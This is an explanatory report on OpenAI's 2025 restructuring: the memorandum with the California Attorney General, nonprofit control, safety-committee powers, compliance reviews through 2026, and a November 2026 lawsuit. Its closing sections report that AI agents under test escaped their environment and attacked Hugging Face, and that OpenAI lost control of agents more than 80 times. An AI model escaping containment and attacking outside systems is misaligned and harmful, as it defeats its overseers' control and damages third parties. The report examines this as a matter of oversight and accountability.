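Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Not for Private Gain described it as nearly the same as the December plan. Taylor had a point about control, but the critics were closer to the truth about the money, because investors would get the uncapped shares they wanted and the nonprofit would lose its claim to profits above the caps.

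Altman wrote to employees that the caps had made sense when it looked as if a single AGI project might dominate, but no longer did because there were now many good AGI companies. That may make a cap less necessary, but it does not explain why the cap had to be removed, since a cap costs investors nothing unless profits are very large. Investors insisted on its removal, which suggests that they thought very large profits were still possible despite the competition.

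### What changed OpenAI's mind

Taylor and Altman both said that OpenAI had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general. Jennings later attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. The talks probably mattered, since the company and a regulator both say they did, but each had a reason to say so. OpenAI needed the goodwill of two officials who had not yet decided whether to object, and elected officials like to take credit for results. Neither side has made public what the offices asked for before May 5 or whether they threatened to sue.

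The civic leaders' role is less certain, and OpenAI did not name them in the announcement. The petition and the open letter had appeared within the previous four weeks, while Jennings had been reviewing the plan for almost seven months. The public campaign may have strengthened the attorneys general's position, or the talks may have been nearly over when it began.

OpenAI also had a business reason to leave power with the nonprofit. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the leading members of Not for Private Gain, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help the company fend off a hostile takeover. Such rights also protect the existing directors from big shareholders such as Microsoft. The report appeared in February 2025, a week after Musk's $97.4 billion bid became public and about seven weeks before the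 petition.

Investors did not block the compromise. Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". This fits the signers' suspicion in April that investors cared more about the caps than about who appointed the directors. Most plausibly, the attorneys general made the December plan too risky to pursue before the funding deadline, and OpenAI found that it could agree to keep nonprofit control while giving up fairly little. The available evidence does not show how much each factor contributed.

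### Control on paper

Five people, four of them from the first letter, wrote to the attorneys general again on May 12. They included Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs. Not for Private Gain (2025) welcomed the new plan as a possible step in the right direction but warned that the promised control could be empty. Because OpenAI had published few details, the group looked at what Delaware law would provide if the company added nothing to it.

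In the 2019 structure, the nonprofit had full management control of the for-profit. A controlling shareholder has much less power. It can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental changes such as a merger, but the directors run the business. The signers quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's remark that shareholders' control is "often latent and indirect". According to press reports, OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors.

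Even the power to dismiss the PBC's directors might not be enough. If the directors put profit ahead of safety because they believe their duty to balance the two requires it, the nonprofit can replace them, but the new directors will have the same legal duty and face the same facts. They may feel bound to make the same decision, even if they expect to lose their seats for it. The signers concluded that the duty itself had to change. Their conclusion seems legally right but probably overstates the practical problem, because balancing leaves directors a lot of discretion, and a nonprofit that cared about safety could choose people who would use that discretion to protect it.

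The attorneys general can require the nonprofit's directors to use their authority for the mission, so the attorneys general would lose power if the directors did. The signers therefore asked Bonta and Jennings to insist that the PBC's certificate of incorporation put the mission and the Charter above all other interests. They also wanted the nonprofit to have powers at least as strong as those in the old company's operating agreement, or, failing that, some other form of independent enforcement.

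Three days later, OpenAI settled one of these questions in a letter telling Bonta that the nonprofit would be able to remove the PBC's directors at any time. OpenAI's lawyers also promised the nonprofit access to the PBC's technology and staff, a smaller right than the old commitment that AGI would belong to the nonprofit. They did not offer to put the mission above profit in the directors' legal duties. The attorneys general obtained that in October, but only for safety and security decisions.

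A different objection concerned the people who would exercise control. When OpenAI later proposed to give the nonprofit a stake worth $100 billion, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject the plan and repeated the group's argument that the nonprofit no longer really controlled the for-profit. Better wording in a certificate would not solve this problem. OpenAI had already answered the petitioners' version of this objection by pointing to its board changes since 2023. Whether the new directors would ever overrule the company on something important remained untested.

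### The September letter on chatbot deaths

While the two offices were reviewing the May plan, reports emerged of deaths linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. A 16-year-old Californian had died by suicide in April after long interactions with the chatbot, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August. On September 5, a few days after the meeting in Wilmington, Bonta and Jennings wrote to Taylor that the deaths were "unacceptable" and that OpenAI's safeguards had not worked.

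The California and Delaware attorneys general presented chatbot safety as a matter of charity law. According to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, they wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. The Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users* reported that they wanted safety to improve before they signed off on the restructuring. An ordinary company whose product harms people can face lawsuits from victims or a consumer protection case, but OpenAI also had to satisfy two officials who could hold up a deal worth billions of dollars to it.

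In his letter of May 5, Altman had described ChatGPT as one of the most direct fulfillments of OpenAI's mission he could imagine. That would have made it difficult for the company to argue that its mission concerns AGI and that a chatbot giving bad answers to a teenager is a different matter. The attorneys general's position also depended on the change of plan announced that day. They could hold the nonprofit responsible for ChatGPT's safety because it controlled the company that made ChatGPT. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have been a shareholder without that control.

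Bonta softened his tone in an interview on September 23. He said he had recently spoken with Altman and other OpenAI leaders about the lawsuit and other reports of harm to children. He was "encouraged" by the conversation and by steps the company had taken, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

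## The October 2025 agreement and its first year

OpenAI gave the Attorney General formal notice of its final plan on October 10 and 13, 2025, about two and a half weeks after Bonta's interview. The plan was to exchange the old capped interests in the business for ordinary shares in the PBC, which OpenAI called a recapitalization. The two sides settled the terms on October 27 in a 28-paragraph *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), and the exchange took place the next day. Paragraphs 1 to 21 are almost entirely promises by OpenAI. Bonta's main promise, in paragraph 22, is not to object.

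### Control of the company

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC through a special class of shares called Class N stock. In paragraphs 2 and 7 of the agreement, OpenAI committed to giving the nonprofit the powers it had described to Bonta in May, which cover the PBC's directors, its mission and any sale of the company. Paragraph 7 also requires the nonprofit's written approval for changes to the PBC's governance guidelines and for most new shares with a vote on directors.

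These rights last only as long as the nonprofit holds the Class N stock, and paragraph 2 lets its board give the stock up. Bonta would probably get advance notice, because giving up the stock would be a change of control, but he could not veto it. To stop it, he would have to argue in court that the directors had broken their duty to the mission. The April letter argued that no price could justify selling control, but the memorandum does not rule out such a sale.

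Other shareholders have some power over the board too. *Not for Private Gain* found that the PBC's certificate of incorporation lets a two-thirds vote of shareholders remove directors, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Such a vote would be difficult to win without the nonprofit, which started with 26 percent of the shares. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90 percent of their votes to reach two-thirds of the total.

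### The nonprofit's stake

The 26 percent figure comes from OpenAI, which valued the stake at about $130 billion. The memorandum sets no ownership share. OpenAI's valuation is above the $97.4 billion that the petitioners had named as a minimum, and more than four times the $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From the October 2025 valuation of roughly $500 billion, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the details of the old profit caps, so outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit received as much as it gave up. Not for Private Gain also raised the concern that the 15-year deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer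 speed over caution, which could affect its decisions about releasing models.

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If investors received only new shares, they bought about 14 percent of the company and diluted existing shareholders proportionally. On that assumption, Not for Private Gain (2026) estimated the nonprofit's stake at 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion. The dilution does not violate the memorandum, and the power to appoint directors does not depend on the percentage. But the dilution makes it slightly easier for other shareholders to remove directors, which would now take about 86 percent of their votes.

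In paragraph 22, Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, without vouching for the price himself. He made his non-objection conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts. Paragraph 28 reserves all his rights, so he could still object if he learned that OpenAI had misled his office about the value. However, the exchange would be hard to undo once investors had paid billions for the new shares.

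The coalition EyesOnOpenAI, whose members include Orson Aguilar, who had signed the April 2025 petition, was not satisfied with this. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation before OpenAI's planned initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, called on the federal Securities and Exchange Commission to get involved as well.

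### Safety and the overlapping boards

Under paragraph 8, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues", a rule Delaware also obtained. On all other issues, such as lobbying, they can still weigh the mission against shareholders' interests.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Paragraph 9 gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions, through a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures or halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so the public does not know which decisions need the committee's approval. Bonta's office should know, because OpenAI had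 to give him the contract.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two model delays and met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had also delayed other models. His testimony is the best public evidence that the safety terms have some effect, although he did not say which models were involved or what worried the committee.

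At first every director except Kolter sat on both the nonprofit's board and the PBC's. Kolter sat only on the nonprofit's, as paragraph 10 requires of the committee's chair. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors is a weak check when the same people sit on both boards. Paragraph 14 therefore required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board, and paragraph 21 requires annual training for directors who serve on both. The PBC's compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

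### If OpenAI wanted to leave California

In paragraph 1 of the agreement, OpenAI promised to keep both of its headquarters in California, but the promise is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law.

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to the move. Under paragraph 20, a notice that omits required information does not count as filed. A complete notice that arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday would count as filed on Monday, and the nonprofit's board could consent no sooner than three weeks later.

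During the 21 days, Bonta could demand more information and hire experts, and the nonprofit would have to pay his reasonable costs. After that, the board could go ahead over his objection. No paragraph gives his determination any legal effect, although paragraph 20 refers to the cost of "making the determination", which sounds like an approval process.

Bonta would then have to sue in the Superior Court in San Francisco, where paragraph 24 requires disputes to be heard. He would argue that OpenAI had broken its promise to stay. OpenAI would probably reply that its directors believed the move served the mission, perhaps because electricity was cheaper in Texas. Judges tend to defer to directors on such questions. The memorandum sets no penalty, so if Bonta won, the judge would have to decide what OpenAI should do.

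The notice requirement also has a drafting gap. It applies when the nonprofit consents to a move, but paragraph 7 does not list relocation among the decisions that need the nonprofit's approval. The PBC could therefore claim that it was free to move its headquarters without asking. That argument would be weak, since the nonprofit also made its promise on behalf of its subsidiaries, but a judge might have to consider it.

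Between such events, Bonta's office can meet under paragraph 18 with senior PBC staff every quarter and with members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. Most of the time, these meetings are his main source of information under the agreement.

### Two verdicts on the deal

California Attorney General Rob Bonta said when he announced the agreement that his office had won concessions that "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose", and that OpenAI would put safety first and stay in California. "Ensure" is too strong, because the promises have exceptions and there is no penalty for breaking them. Still, although Bonta had no power to approve the restructuring, he obtained regular meetings and advance notice of decisions that OpenAI might otherwise have made in private.

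In November 2025 Not for Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, the December 2024 plan, but "still inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. Almost any form of nonprofit control was better than that plan. The group's criticism came from comparing the deal with the 2019 structure. Under the deal, the mission no longer comes first in every decision, and the nonprofit has no right to govern AGI beyond its safety powers and its power over the board.

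The group thought Bonta might gain influence over OpenAI in practice. He can regulate less of the business through charity law because the nonprofit controls less of it than it used to. But he can now enforce specific promises, where before he would have had to prove a general breach of the directors' duties.

### The terms in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Not for Private Gain published a review of all 20 commitments in early September. The table gives its ratings for six of them.

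| Paragraph | OpenAI's commitment | Rating | Public evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the PBC's certificate, but the Hugging Face attack raised doubts about practice |
| 11 | The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about two delays |
| 13 | The PBC gives the nonprofit staff and resources free of charge | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC |
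| 14 | A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | None yet |
| 15 | Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market |
| 17 | The PBC reports publicly on its mission every year | To be determined | No report yet |

The group rated eight of the 20 commitments "presumed compliant", generally because it found no sign of a breach. For example, nothing about Bonta's meetings with OpenAI is public.

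On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation addressed the missing director by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer. Paragraph 14 refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP meaning the nonprofit), which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025 and so exclude Christiano. But the more natural reading is that the paragraph was meant to add a second independent voice by the deadline, and even OpenAI's critics accept that Christiano met the requirement.

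Critics of the deal, probably the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, published the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) around its first anniversary. The report mentions its publishers' May 2026 letter to Bonta, and the coalition had sent him a letter about the same concerns. The *Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, since nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards. It called Christiano's appointment "last minute", although the deadline was still seven weeks away.

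The *OpenAI Report Card* wrongly states that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee properly. The closest clause is paragraph 13, which requires the PBC to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit can therefore demand staff for the committee, but no term specifically obliges it to. A board that left the committee without support might be neglecting its general duty to the mission, but that would be harder to prove than the breach of a specific term.

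The critics also wrote that OpenAI had dropped safety from the nonprofit's mission as part of the restructuring. Fortune (2026) reported that the word "safely" was gone from the mission statement in a tax form for 2024, released in November 2025. But Paragraph 3 protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The new wording on the tax form may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it does not change the certificate or break the agreement.

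The complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to investigate. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors, but paragraph 15 lets the PBC's board decide whether a director's outside interests matter. OpenAI could therefore comply with the memorandum even if its directors had business interests that many outsiders would consider disqualifying.

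### The Musk verdict

A few weeks before the trial in which Kolter testified, OpenAI asked Bonta and Jennings to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

The jury decided against Musk because he sued too late. That finding does not settle whether OpenAI's leaders misused charitable assets, which was the question the petitioners had put to Bonta. It also does not bind Bonta, who was not suing in that case and has ten years to enforce a charitable trust.

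### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he called the attack, which involved about 700 agents over two and a half days, "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper supervision, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

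OpenAI's disclosures support part of this. Not for Private Gain recounted that on June 27 staff had linked suspicious agent activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not have to stop. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, before the attack.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleged that the company had answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If he is right, the regular meetings under paragraph 18, which were meant to give his office "timely information", had not given him what he needed.

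OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI. Many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to testimony to Congress cited in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). But the fact that other companies share the problem does not answer the accusation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

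Bonta based the case on two laws that apply to businesses generally, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The opening paragraphs of the complaint mention neither the memorandum nor charitable trust. The agreement does not bar the case, because paragraph 23 preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

Bonta may have had practical reasons for choosing these laws. Paragraph 8 governs what directors may consider but sets no safety standard for the company. To prove a breach, he would need evidence that the directors had put something other than the mission first, but according to the public record, employees decided to keep the tests running. The committee's approval right might be more useful to him if the unpublished contract required OpenAI to ask the committee before resuming the tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the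 earlier escapes.

The Unfair Competition Law also provides for a penalty, which the memorandum does not. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but the court could count far more violations if it found that OpenAI had misled many customers. Bonta is also seeking the profits from the alleged violations and orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would matter much more to the company. Because the nonprofit is also a defendant, some of the money could come from the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.
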